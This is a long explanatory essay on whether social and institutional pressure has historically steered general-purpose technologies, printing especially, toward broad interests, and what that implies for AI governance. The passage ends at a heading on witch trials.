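# Do social and institutional pressures steer general-purpose technologies toward broad human interests?

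## What is being claimed, and how could it be tested?

A general-purpose technology spreads across much of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the usual examples. Economists coined the term in the early 1990s to help explain long-run growth. People have since begun using it in a different argument, about how well societies manage powerful inventions.

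People who make this argument usually say that earlier general-purpose technologies did harm at first, or served only a few people, until voters, unions, courts, regulators and customers pushed back and steered them toward broad interests. Broad interests are those shared by most of the people affected, including people without votes or money, such as health, income, safety and freedom. Because artificial intelligence (AI) is also a general-purpose technology, they conclude that societies will steer it too.

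*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) gives the academic version of this hope, in which AI resembles electricity or computing, "where steady progress, diffusion, and regulation gradually take hold". The paper also describes the rival possibility that AI is a real break from the past, in which case familiar trends and tools of government could quickly become obsolete. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" is probably the best-known recent case for continuity. Whichever side is right about AI, the historical premise needs to be examined separately, because it combines a claim about how things turned out with a claim about why.

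### Which technologies count

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who introduced the term, defined general-purpose technologies in their 1995 article by their "potential for pervasive use in a wide range of sectors" and their "technological dynamism". Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb explain the mechanism in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*. An advance in the industry that makes the technology raises the productivity of research in the industries that use it. Those industries develop new products and ways of working, which prompt the producing industry to improve the technology again. The electric motor is the standard example. It saved energy, but factories gained much more once each machine had its own motor, because managers could arrange machines in the order of the work instead of crowding them around a central drive shaft.

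Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey (2017), in *General purpose technologies in theory, application and controversy*, use a longer test with six characteristics. A general-purpose technology evolves with a cluster of supporting technologies. It makes many further inventions possible, and some of these transform economic, social or political life. It has no close substitutes and a wide array of applications, and it starts out crude. They then condense the test into two definitions. The narrow one requires that the technology "has many uses" across most of the economy, while the wide one requires only that it be "widely used" there.

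Whether printing counts as a general-purpose technology depends on which definition is used. A press does one generic thing, making copies, and people in nearly every trade came to rely on the copies. Printing therefore qualifies under the wide definition, as do the railway, the motor vehicle, the aeroplane and the three-masted sailing ship. Under the narrow definition its status is disputable, because it depends on whether printing a Bible, a banknote and a price list counts as three uses or one. Bekar and colleagues prefer the wide definition, which also suits the present question, if only because optimists so often cite printing.

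Some scholars recognise only two or three general-purpose technologies since the Industrial Revolution, too few to support a strong forecast. The wide definition supplies more cases, but some of them also did serious harm. The three-masted ship opened up global trade and encouraged joint-stock companies and marine insurance, but it also carried enslaved Africans to the colonies and made European colonialism possible on several continents. It passes all six tests because none of them concerns human welfare. Classifying AI as a general-purpose technology therefore does not, by itself, show whether it will turn out well.

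Bekar and colleagues deliberately leave economic effects out of their definitions. If a technology had to disrupt the whole economy to count as general-purpose, nobody could test whether general-purpose technologies always do so. They argue that lasers qualify, for example, even though lasers fitted into the existing economy without disrupting it. Good outcomes should be left out of the definition for the same reason. Anyone who counts only the technologies that turned out well has assumed the answer when choosing the sample, which is a selection effect.

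The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that the histories of steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to justify a single category. Bekar and colleagues reply that all three share the six characteristics and that the category has proved useful in models of growth. That seems a fair defence of the concept for growth theory, but a category that helps to model productivity may not help much in predicting who will win a fight over how people use a technology.

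Agrawal and colleagues assumed for their analysis that AI is a general-purpose technology, but they called the question open. AI might, for instance, be a late stage of computing, an older general-purpose technology. The OECD judged in 2025 that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, appears to have the defining characteristics. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, consider it both as a general-purpose technology and as an "invention in the method of invention", meaning a tool that changes how research is done. The differences between general-purpose technologies may matter more than whether AI is one. Agrawal and colleagues point out that the literature has focused on what these technologies have in common, although each brings a distinct benefit: steam supplied power, the internet supplied communication, and AI,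 on their account, supplies cheap prediction. AI could resemble electricity in every respect an economist lists and still differ in how much leverage it leaves to people who do not own it. Leverage here means the power to make those who control a technology worse off, for example by striking, voting, suing or refusing to buy.

### Three claims that travel together

The benefit claim is that general-purpose technologies eventually left most people better off. The pressure claim is stronger. It is that social and institutional pressure caused much of the benefit by changing a technology's design, price, spread or permitted uses. Steering means a change of this kind caused by such pressure. The reliability claim is stronger still. It is that pressure works dependably enough for the earlier cases to predict the next one. After establishing the benefit claim, it is easy to assume the other two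 without separate evidence.

The benefit claim can be true even where the pressure claim is false. Suppose an island has a single maker of refrigerators. In the first year a refrigerator costs 1,000 crowns and only the rich own one. In the tenth year, after many summers of marches, a householders' league wins a law that caps the price at 400. By the fifteenth year nearly every kitchen has a refrigerator and food poisoning is rare. But the price was already 350 when the law passed, because the maker's costs had been falling all along and it earned more by selling to everybody than by selling to the rich. Neither the league nor its cap made any difference.

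A second version of the story changes one fact. The maker, safe from rivals, meant to keep the price at 1,000 permanently and cut it to 400 only because the law forced it to. In this version, the league brought about most of the gain. A visitor in the fifteenth year who saw the full kitchens, read the statute and heard the old marchers' stories could not tell the two versions apart. The price records from before the law would show which one was true.

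The reliability claim does not follow from the pressure claim. Pressure might have worked in three famous cases and failed in ten forgotten ones. It might have worked because of some condition, such as employers' need for workers, that will not hold next time. Pressure can also work against broad interests, as when an established industry lobbies to keep a better rival off the market.

### Determinism and social shaping

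One source of doubt about the pressure claim is technological determinism, the view that technology follows a course largely of its own and society adapts to it. Karl Marx wrote that the hand-mill produces a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill one of industrial capitalists. Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, split the idea into two propositions: that inventions arrive in a roughly fixed order, and that a technology in use imposes a pattern of social relations. In support of the first, he noted that several people often make the same discovery at about the same time and that most advances look incremental in retrospect. Hero of Alexandria had made a toy steam engine, but nobody could build an economical one until metalworkers could cast large cylinders accurately. As for the second, craftsmen with hand tools could work at home and choose their hours, while steam power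 required operatives to come to the factory and keep to its timetable. Heilbroner called his position a "soft determinism" and admitted that he knew of no empirical studies of the fixed order. Some people now defend harder versions. Mechanize, a company dedicated to automating the whole economy, published a post titled "The future of AI is already written". Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replied that people can still speed up some technologies relative to others.

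The opposing view is that people's wants, along with prices, laws and institutions, decide what gets invented and what becomes of it. EBSCO's *Technological determinism*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of companies developing new drugs because people want treatments. Resilience's *The Dialectic of Tech and Society* (2022) cites Lewis Mumford's observation that steam was used to open heavy temple doors centuries before anyone put it to more practical use. It also cites Murray Bookchin on the Iroquois and the Inca, who used very similar tools although Iroquois society was growing more egalitarian and Inca society was rigidly hierarchical. Heilbroner himself gives what may be the most useful example. Manufacture with interchangeable parts appeared in France and then independently in England, but did not catch on in either country for lack of government interest or a market. It succeeded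 in the United States, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and there was no guild tradition.

Optimists can be too quick to assume that social shaping is beneficial. The public did not turn a technology toward broad interests in any of these examples. Interchangeable parts spread because they suited a government and employers with high wage bills, and the Inca hierarchy was as much a social arrangement as Iroquois equality. If hard determinism were true, the pressure claim would be false, but refuting determinism is not enough to establish the claim.

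Dotson (2015) treats belief in determinism as antidemocratic in its effects, because people who think a technology is unavoidable have little reason to try to govern it. Heilbroner thought the force of determinism varies with the period. He tied it to an age in which technical change was no longer held back but the agencies for controlling it were "still rudimentary". If he was right, the question has no general answer, and one has to ask how much control there was in each case and who held it.

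### What an optimist has to show

In *Techno-Optimism*, Danaher defines techno-optimism as the belief that good outweighs bad, or will one day, and that technology is a large part of the reason. He identifies four premises that holders of this belief must defend: a statement of the facts, present or predicted; a set of values by which to judge those facts; the claim that good prevails by those values; and the claim that technology plays a key part in making it prevail.

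Danaher takes the psychologist Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* as a model of how to fill in the first three. Pinker cites some 250 to 300 years of improvement in life expectancy, child mortality, poverty and much else. Because he chooses many values at once, a critic can't easily say that he picked the wrong one. The improvement is evidence for something like the benefit claim, but it doesn't show how much came from pressure on technologies and how much from the technologies themselves or from growth in general. Danaher also notes that a person can be right to be optimistic about the present and wrong about the future.

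Danaher raises the pressure claim when he considers the objection that technology alone is insufficient. People can use inventions for good or ill (the nuclear bomb is his example), so a society needs institutions that pick out the good ideas. He names four: markets select what is profitable, democracies what the majority prefers, scientific institutions what is replicable and passes peer judgement, and legal and regulatory bodies what fits the official rules. He concedes that none of them selects specifically for whatever makes the good prevail, though profit and popularity may correlate roughly with it. The optimist's case depends heavily on that correlation, so an optimist has to explain why it should be close and why it should stay close when the technology changes.

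Danaher ends by distinguishing two kinds of optimist. The determinist expects technology to improve things without human control or input. Danaher thinks this view is indefensible because nobody knows enough about future technology. The agency-based optimist holds that a good outcome is possible, perhaps probable, but depends on people choosing the right goals and building the right institutions. On this view, believing in the outcome makes it more likely because belief motivates action. His evidence for this effect comes from studies of individuals, including people with idealised views of their romantic partners and patients with HIV or breast cancer. The weakest part of his case is his own extension of these findings to whole societies.

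Even if agency-based optimism is correct, it supports much less than the argument about AI requires. That argument predicts that societies will steer AI because they steered electricity. Danaher argues only that a good outcome is possible if people work for it. His version rules out becoming complacent on the grounds that pressure has always worked before.

### Four questions for every case

To get from these distinctions to evidence, one can put the same four questions to each historical case.

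1. Who applied pressure? The answer should name people or institutions with some leverage, such as a union, an electorate, a court or a boycott. A firm that cuts its price only because its costs have fallen has responded to no pressure in this sense.
2. What changed in the technology or its use? Pressure that produced speeches and inquiries but left design, price, spread and permitted uses as they were did not steer anything.
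3. Who gained, and how soon? The gains may have gone to most people or to one well-organised group. The response lag matters as well: the time from a technology's wide use, or from the first good evidence of harm, to an effective correction. The starting point is often debatable. Bekar and colleagues say that the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, and they decline to name the year in which it became one.
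4. What would probably have happened otherwise? This is the counterfactual, and the island shows why nothing else can stand in for it.

The counterfactual is the hardest of these to establish, but one way to test it is to look for a place that had the effect without the supposed cause. Heilbroner quotes the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who complained about engineers who credited the typewriter with bringing women into office work and the typesetting machine with making the great modern newspaper possible. Gilfillan pointed out that Japan had women office workers and great modern newspapers with practically no help from either machine. The same method works just as well on claims about pressure. If a technology became cheap and safe at about the same time in countries with strong unions and in countries with none, the unions probably deserve less credit than they get. Timing also helps, as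 it did with refrigerator prices, because an improvement that was well under way before the campaign began needs another explanation.

Such comparisons are always imperfect, partly because countries copy one another's machines and laws, so a place without a movement may still benefit from one abroad. Owners also sometimes give way early because they expect a law, and the records then show a voluntary change even though pressure caused it. Answers to the fourth question will mostly be judgements of probability.

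No single case can establish the reliability claim. Testing it would require a set of cases, including failures, chosen without regard to how they turned out. It would also require knowing whether anyone has as much leverage over advanced AI as the people who applied pressure had in the successful cases. Advanced AI here means AI that can do most paid work, including AI research, and can act with little supervision. Strikers, for example, have leverage only while the owner needs their work.

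## Why would pressure on a technology favour the many rather than the few?

People with leverage over a technology usually use it for themselves. A union wants higher wages for its members, a railway wants fewer trucks on the roads, and a minister wants to stay in office. Their pressure serves broad interests only when their aims happen to match what most affected people need, or when opposing pressures produce a compromise that most people can accept. Otherwise it serves narrow interests, meaning those of owners, rulers, one industry or another small group where these conflict with broad interests. Theories of markets and politics give some guidance on when to expect each outcome.

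### Four routes for pressure

Buyers can refuse a product or go to a competitor at any time, without organising. George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), compared buying to voting. A traveller who takes the train votes for trains with his pocketbook, a large shipper votes many times a day, and somebody who never travels does not vote. People therefore have influence in proportion to what they spend, so a poor village that badly needs a cheap water pump has very little.

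Buyers also have little reason to consider externalities, the harms and benefits to people outside the transaction. The owner of a fast car enjoys the speed while the neighbours breathe the exhaust. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a review of some forty years of environmental and safety policy, finds this pattern typical of innovation. The benefits tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while the harms tend to arrive late and spread over everyone.

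Courts and regulators can act on some of what the market leaves out. To bring a case, people usually have to show who harmed them and how badly. A farmer whose barn burns down after a spark from a passing locomotive can sue the railway for damages, but when a thousand chimneys make the air slightly dirtier for ten million people, no one's share of the harm is large enough to justify a lawyer's fee. Even when the defendant is obvious, the American legal system often fails to hold corporations and their executives to account, according to the economist Anat Admati, a contributor to *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues.

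Regulators can act without waiting for a victim to sue. In a democracy they answer to elected politicians, so elections help to decide whose interests they consider. Giving each citizen one vote corrects for wealth but ignores how much each voter has at stake. A family living beside a runway has no more votes than a family living far from any airport. Foreigners and people not yet born have no votes, though both may have to live with the technology. Stigler thought that democracies carry out the strong preferences of majorities and many strong preferences of minorities, but disregard weak preferences whoever holds them. When a harm is spread thinly over a whole population, each person has only a weak preference for preventing it.

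Workers can stop production by striking. Unions look after their members, whose interests often overlap with those of other workers but sometimes conflict with everybody else's. Stigler describes how American building unions used building codes to oppose labour-saving materials. Machines that replace workers also make strikes less effective just when workers most want to strike, which is why automation and bargaining power matter so much in Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson's history of technology. More people can protest, including those without jobs or votes. Protest suits people with a strong grievance who live close enough to gather, but it works poorly against slow or invisible harms.

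Finally, a government can supply a technology itself or pay others to do so, which lets it reach people whom firms can't serve profitably. But officials tend to see people as constituencies. Stigler observed that they spread American television channels over many small communities, although a different allocation would have earned the industry more. Taxpayers each pay a little for such decisions and rarely hear about them, and people in other countries get nothing. The government must also be able to afford the technology. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) reports that in 2021 the United States allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, about what Google spent on its DeepMind laboratory alone.

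### Why small groups out-organise large ones

Suppose a proposed rule would shield ten manufacturers from competition. It would cost 100 million people $5 each, or $500 million, and earn the firms $30 million each, or $300 million. The country would lose a net $200 million.

Now suppose that a $10 million lobbying campaign would raise the rule's chance of passing by 50 percentage points. The campaign is worth $15 million to each firm, so any one of them would pay for all of it even if the other nine refused to help. An equally effective campaign against the rule would be worth $250 million to the public but only $2.50 to each person, so nobody would fund it alone. Nobody has much reason to contribute a dollar either, since one dollar will not change the result and people who give nothing will still benefit if others pay. Most people will not even find out about the rule, because the $5 at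 stake is not worth the time it takes to read about it.

In *collective action* (2008), an entry in a dictionary of economics, Olson sets out the general argument, which he first published in 1965. When a group wins something that all its members will enjoy whether or not they helped, each member does better by leaving the work to others. A member who acts alone gets a tenth of the benefit in a group of ten identical members, which may be enough to make acting worthwhile, but only a millionth in a group of a million. So small groups can often act together, and large ones usually cannot unless they have what Olson calls selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributed. Unions have used the closed shop, which makes membership a condition of employment, and the picket line. American farm organisations deducted their dues from the rebates that farmers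 got from cooperatives. Econlib describes the resulting lobbying as a by-product, because the organisation sells its members something useful and spends the surplus on politics.

Olson's book is mainly about how any group gets its members to pay at all, as Knowledge Problem's *Concentrated Benefits and Dispersed Costs* points out, though people often cite him for the slogan in that title. Established groups tend to be better at getting members to pay. The unemployed, for example, have no jobs that could require membership and no workplace to picket. Olson found no major country in which most consumers belonged to an organisation working mainly for consumers. He concluded that collective action has, on the whole, a "strong anti-egalitarian and pro-establishment impact".

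He allowed an exception for "encompassing" organisations. A union that covers one factory can benefit from a rule that costs the country ten times what the union gains, because outsiders pay nearly all the cost. A union federation that covers half the workforce would impose much of the cost on its own members. Pressure from very broad organisations should therefore match broad interests more closely.

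Olson's argument applies to people who are rational and self-interested, and many people are more public-spirited than that. People also join in when it takes almost no effort. In 2014 the television comedian John Oliver criticised an American proposal on broadband regulation, and his viewers sent the regulator almost 80,000 nearly identical comments. The regulator later adopted stricter rules. But Susan Dudley, who tells the story in Lancieri and colleagues, notes that Amazon, Netflix and Facebook also generally favoured such rules for internet providers, so the episode is weak evidence that an unorganised public can win on its own.

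### How industries acquire regulation

Stigler used similar reasoning to explain why regulation exists. He proposed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit, whereas most economists then assumed that governments regulated to correct market failures. This is the theory of regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used that phrase in his article. He was inspired by his earlier work with Claire Friedland, which found no evidence that regulation had made electricity cheaper.

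An industry can ask the state for cash, barriers to new competitors, measures against substitute products or fixed prices. Cash attracts newcomers who claim a share, so in Stigler's example, oil refiners preferred import quotas. The quotas cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been just as attractive to the industry.

Measures against substitutes matter most for new technologies. When trucks began to take freight from American railways, the railways sought state limits on truck weight. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but to 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Stigler compared the limits in all 48 states in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where railways carried freight over longer distances and so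 faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were better. These three factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheeled trucks and a quarter for six-wheeled ones. Officials who only wanted to protect the roads would also have allowed heavier trucks on better surfaces, so the results are consistent with a mixture of lobbying and public purpose.

The claim that industries acquire regulation "as a rule" has not held up well. Cass Sunstein, who oversaw federal rule-making from 2009 to 2012, calls it false and "even a kind of fairy tale" in his essay for Lancieri and colleagues. Carmakers fought a 2014 rule that required rear-view cameras in new cars, at a projected cost of more than $600 million a year. Sunstein worked on many such rules, so he is hardly neutral, but it is hard to see how an industry could have acquired a rule it fought. He worries instead about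 "epistemic capture", in which regulators who have been neither threatened nor bribed believe only part of the truth, perhaps because they hear mostly from one side.

Sam Peltzman, a colleague of Stigler's at Chicago, suggests a version of Stigler's theory that fits more of the evidence. Industries often, perhaps usually, resist new regulation, but once it exists they strongly influence how it works, because they have the staff and the knowledge and stay involved after the public has lost interest. Even rules that make a technology safer can then protect its largest makers from competition. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives his example of American drug approval, whose costs large companies can bear far more easily than small innovators can. Judging a historical case therefore requires looking at the decades after a law passed as well as the campaign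 for it.

### What pushes the other way

If Olson and Stigler had described all the forces at work, there would be few cases of successful steering to explain. John Kenneth Galbraith gave the best-known account of the opposing forces. In *American Capitalism* (1952), he argued that concentrated power provokes countervailing power, organised leverage that offsets the power of those who own or run something. His examples, in a later passage reproduced by the bookseller Powell's, are unions facing large corporations, retail chains facing large producers, and farmers' cooperatives facing the companies they dealt with. According to Econlib's summary, he concluded that these competing centres of power protected consumers.

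Olson objected that Galbraith took the organising for granted, since workers who would gain from a union do not automatically have one. In Galbraith's examples, each group also buys from, sells to or works for the powerful party and so has something to withhold, though he does not stress this in that passage. People who merely live downwind of a polluter have no such leverage. A retail chain that forces a producer to cut its price will pass the saving on to shoppers only if the chain has competitors of its own.

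Rival industries are probably a more dependable ally of the public than organised consumers. Solar, wind and gas companies may welcome rules on coal, as Sunstein notes. Organised customers can help too. In Stigler's study of when states began to license various occupations, veterinarians were the only group whose customers were well defined. Those customers were livestock farmers, and states with a lot of livestock licensed veterinarians later. Stigler admitted that his licensing results were weak overall, but this one fits the theory. But such allies act in their own interest. In Bruce Yandle's story of the bootleggers and the Baptists, which Dudley recalls, Baptists campaigned on moral grounds to ban Sunday sales of liquor, and bootleggers quietly supported the ban because it brought them customers.

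Elections and scandals work by turning weak preferences into strong ones. Stigler pointed out that no politician can win office with only the votes of people who mildly oppose each special favour. A scandal changes this because millions of people learn, without any effort, about something they would never have looked up. The law behind the rear-view camera rule is named after Cameron Gulbransen, a small boy who died when his father reversed over him. Admati observes that bad systems can last as long as the public's attention is elsewhere, which in banking, her field, is most of the time.

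In Peltzman's account of American trucking, the broad interest won only after circumstances had made the existing arrangement too expensive for the government. By 1971 regulation had kept freight prices high for years, mostly to the benefit of truckers and their union. A White House committee on which Peltzman served proposed more competition, but Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, killed the plan because truckers and union members in nearly every district had frightened his colleagues. A few years later, as president, Ford demanded a bill within 18 months, and within five years every item on the committee's list was law. Consumers had not organised in the meantime, but inflation had made falling prices valuable to politicians, and the government was losing billions of dollars on a bankrupt railway it had taken over.

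Admati cites a 2014 study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, which found that economic elites and organised business groups had substantial independent influence on American policy, while average citizens had little or none. Average citizens may still get what they want when elites want it too, but then they benefit without having exerted any pressure.

### The dilemma of control

All of these theories assume that people know what to object to. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, doubted that they would know in time. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote in 1980, in a passage quoted by TechLiberation's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018). By the time the need is obvious, he added, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. The harms of a new technology depend on how people use it, and at first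 hardly anyone does. Later, factories, jobs and habits depend on it and, in Olson's terms, its beneficiaries have had time to organise to defend it.

Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes are quick to find and cheap to correct. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the warning signs he looked for: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. He applied them to nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. A network of many small units gives up some economies of scale but makes it easier to change course. Genus and Stirling also point out that he wanted the affected people to take part in decisions but never explained how to decide who they were or how to give them real influence.

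Path dependence makes late correction harder still. An outcome is path dependent when it reflects the sequence of earlier choices as well as present conditions. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. The British engineer George Stephenson built early railways with a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches because he had worked with it on coal tramways near Newcastle. Engineers have mostly favoured a wider gauge, yet over half of the world's railway routes still use his. The economist Paul David named three conditions that produce such persistence: the parts of a system must fit one another, each user gains when others make the same choice, and investments are hard to reverse. Electricity grids and computer networks seem to meet all three.

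Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once most drivers keep to one side, it is useless to offer any one of them a small payment to switch. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed that ordinary taxes and subsidies may fail to dislodge a technology for the same reason. In one version of his model, technique A is worth 10 to its first user and 19 to someone who adopts it after 90 others. Technique B is worth only 4 to its first user but would be worth 31 after 90 adoptions. Each newcomer picks A because it is worth more to them at the time, so nobody adopts B.

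With the same numbers, waiting makes the subsidy more expensive. At the outset, a government could launch B by subsidising roughly the first 20 users, paying each no more than about 6. After 90 people have adopted A, it would have to subsidise about 50 users, starting at 15 for the first, and would spend about six times as much in total.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that markets can often escape such traps. The owner of B could sell below cost at first and recover the loss later, so bad outcomes should be rare if people can foresee the payoffs and coordinate. Puffert replies that foresight is usually poor when a technology is new. Their remedy is also least likely to work on externalities, because it relies on somebody profiting from the better technique, and there is usually no profit in sparing bystanders a harm that nobody pays to avoid.

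Societies have managed to control some technologies, though Collingridge's dilemma, taken literally, would make this impossible. Parson reports estimates that deaths from American coal-fired power stations fell from 23,600 a year in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened. In his view, most of the successes involved harms that science already understood, even when the technology was new, because new machines still emit familiar chemicals. Advocates of control often lost the first dispute or two, then won as the damage grew and the remedies got cheaper. Control of civil aviation and nuclear power succeeded for different reasons. Their risks were hard to calculate, but a fairly small number of competent organisations could build in several layers of protection, and nobody seriously opposed strict safety rules.

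Control was slower when a technology caused harm in a way scientists had not yet discovered, as with the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer. Parson also expects technologies that give people a general capability to be hard to control, because their risks depend on what millions of users choose to do. Almost all general-purpose technologies fit that description. He considers AI harder still, because it is so loosely defined that a rule is likely to cover too much or too little.

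### When steering should work

Together these theories imply five conditions under which pressure is likely to correct a technology's harms. The conditions make pressure more likely to succeed, but successful pressure can still serve narrow interests, as it did when railways used their considerable leverage to hold back trucks.

- People can see the harm and trace it to a cause. Otherwise courts have no defendant, voters have no grievance and buyers have no reason to go elsewhere.
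- The people who bear the harm have leverage, or have allies with leverage who want the same thing. Chesterman sees a "catastrophic mismatch between leverage and interest" among those who could govern AI.
- There is an affordable alternative, such as a cleaner fuel, a safer design or a rival supplier. Owners and users give way more easily when changing costs them little, and a regulator can answer the claim that nothing else would work.
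- There is time to react. The response lag has to be shorter than the time the harm takes to become severe. Parson counts late environmental controls as successes only because nature was forgiving enough to wait for them.
- Errors can be reversed at a bearable cost. A city can replace a bad fleet of buses within a few years, but removing a dam takes far longer, and nobody can bring back a species that the dam wiped out.

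## Did printing come to serve broad interests?

Johannes Gutenberg set up Europe's first press with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450. By 1500, printers had worked in more than 200 European cities and the price of books had fallen by two-thirds. Printing, a general-purpose technology at least on a wide definition, brought cheap schoolbooks, newspapers and the spread of science. Optimists often put it first in their lists of well-managed inventions. But printers also sold manuals for hunting witches and propaganda for religious wars. For most of the period up to 1710, the people who tried hardest to control printing were rulers and churchmen who wanted to silence others.

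### What the cities gained

Economists who looked for an effect of printing on national productivity found none. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, compared cities instead. Few cities have usable income records, so he used population. Deaths outnumbered births in early modern towns, so a town grew only if it attracted migrants, and migrants went where there was work. Cities where printers set up in the 1400s grew 60% faster between 1500 and 1600 than otherwise similar cities. They had grown no faster than the others in the century before.

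Printers might have picked towns that were about to boom. To account for this, Dittmar used each town's distance from Mainz. Casting good type took a precise mix of lead, tin and antimony, and the few people who knew it kept it secret. The first known published instructions date from 1540. Nearly all the early printers were Germans, most of them trained by Gutenberg's circle, and they spread outward from Mainz. A town near Mainz was therefore more likely to get a press early, for a reason unrelated to its prospects. If such towns grew faster after printing arrived but not before, the press is a likely explanation. Economists call a variable used this way an instrument.

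Towns near Mainz grew faster after 1500. Using distance from Mainz as an instrument, Dittmar estimated that cities with a press grew by an extra 78 percentage points over the century, against about 20 in a simple comparison. As a check, Dittmar also tested distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and found no significant effect for any of them.

The method would give a wrong estimate if being near Mainz helped towns after 1500 for reasons other than printing, such as a shift in trade toward the Rhineland. Dittmar controlled for ports, navigable rivers and many other factors, but he could not control for everything. The margin of error on the larger estimate also runs from almost zero to about double the estimate. Dittmar estimates that printing accounted for between 18% and 68% of the growth of European cities in that century, so the direction of the effect is much more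 certain than its size.

Most of the extra growth occurred in ports. In cities without a harbour it was small and could have been due to chance. Dittmar argues that printed books taught people to trade, and ports could profit most from such skills. The first known printed mathematics book, the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, was written for young men who hoped to become merchants, and printers later produced hundreds of manuals on bookkeeping, interest and currency conversion. But his main sample contains only 16 ports with early presses, so a few unusual cities might account for much of the result.

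A city can grow without life improving for most of its people. The urban middle classes bought most of the books. Books did help some poor people rise. Thomas Platter wandered Europe penniless, started school at 18, made rope in Zurich to pay for his books and became a wealthy schoolmaster and printer. However, Dittmar also found that skilled workers' wages rose relative to those of unskilled workers after a press arrived, and most Europeans still lived in the countryside and could not read.

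### Competition, pamphlets and schools

The benefits depended on what printers chose to print. *New media and competition* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2019) found that cities grew faster where printers produced more business education material, and were more likely to reform their institutions where printers produced more Protestant writing. Competition among printers helped determine what they printed. *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (2015), a Naked Capitalism column on the same research, reports that cities with more printing firms on the eve of the Reformation later produced more Protestant works, even after accounting for the amount and kind of their earlier printing.

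Competition among printers might only have been a sign of a lively city, so the researchers looked at what happened when printers died prematurely. Using records of more than 7,000 firms, Dittmar found in *New media, competition and growth* that the dead printer's firm produced less, but newcomers entered the market and competition stayed higher afterwards. The links between competition, content and outcomes remained when Dittmar and Seabold used only the changes in competition caused by these deaths.

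This put some pressure on printers, since a reader who disliked one printer's list could go to another shop, but nobody had designed it. Printing was too new for guild rules to cover it, and in most places princes and the Church left the trade alone for the first fifty years. The main obstacle to entering the trade was money, because a full set of equipment cost as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years. Later, established printers and city councils worked to restrict competition. Primary Sources on Copyright, an archive of historical documents, describes how they did this in Germany through ordinances and printers' societies, partly by limiting membership of the trade. This resembles the pattern Stigler described, in which established firms use regulation to keep out competitors.

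The church and the state were sometimes more important customers than ordinary readers. According to *Print and the Reformation*, the first printers produced too many copies of the same few texts and ran out of money, and the publishers who survived came to depend on church and state purchases.

In 1517 Martin Luther attacked abuses in the Catholic Church, and printers in several cities were soon selling his theses. In *Printing and Protestants*, Rubin (2014) also used distance from Mainz as an instrument and estimated that a city with a press by 1500 was at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. His 2012 draft had put the effect at 52 points, so its size is uncertain. Most people could not read Luther's pamphlets. The historian Euan Cameron, quoted in a 2011 draft by Rubin, thinks literacy may not have passed 30% even in the most sophisticated towns, so people probably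 heard the pamphlets read aloud in inns, workshops and marketplaces.

*Adopting a new religion*, a study of German territories, gives more weight to local lords, who found it less risky to convert once a strong neighbour had done so. Both accounts could be right, since cheap pamphlets may have made the new religion available while politics may have determined who adopted it.

Dittmar and Meisenzahl (2018), in *Public Goods Institutions, Human Capital, and Growth*, studied 239 German-speaking cities, of which 103 adopted Reformation laws known as church ordinances. Wittenberg passed the first in 1522, and most of the others had passed by 1555. The laws set up compulsory schools, free for the poor, and provided medical care and poor relief. They also put church income into an audited "common chest" to discourage theft. By 1800 these cities were about 24 to 37% larger than comparable cities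 without such laws, while cities that became Protestant without passing an ordinance saw no extra growth.

Reforming cities may have already been more dynamic. To address this, Dittmar and Meisenzahl used outbreaks of plague between 1500 and 1522, which struck fairly randomly and discredited city elites, many of whom fled. Each outbreak raised the chance that a city would adopt an ordinance by about 14 percentage points. But their plague-based growth estimate implies that an ordinance made a city five times as large by 1800. That is hard to believe, so the smaller figures are probably more accurate.

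Most of the pressure came from citizens whom the ruling families had shut out of power. Augsburg's council tried to stay neutral in religion until rioting artisans forced it to yield, and in Wittenberg popular pressure drove the council to defy the local prince. This is the clearest case of pressure from below in the early history of printing. However, the citizens were using pamphlets to put pressure on town councils, and the resulting ordinances affected printing mainly through the schools, which trained new readers. Even in the schools, the reformers mostly wanted to produce competent administrators and clergy. The benefits to business came later and were unplanned.

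### Witch trials and religious war

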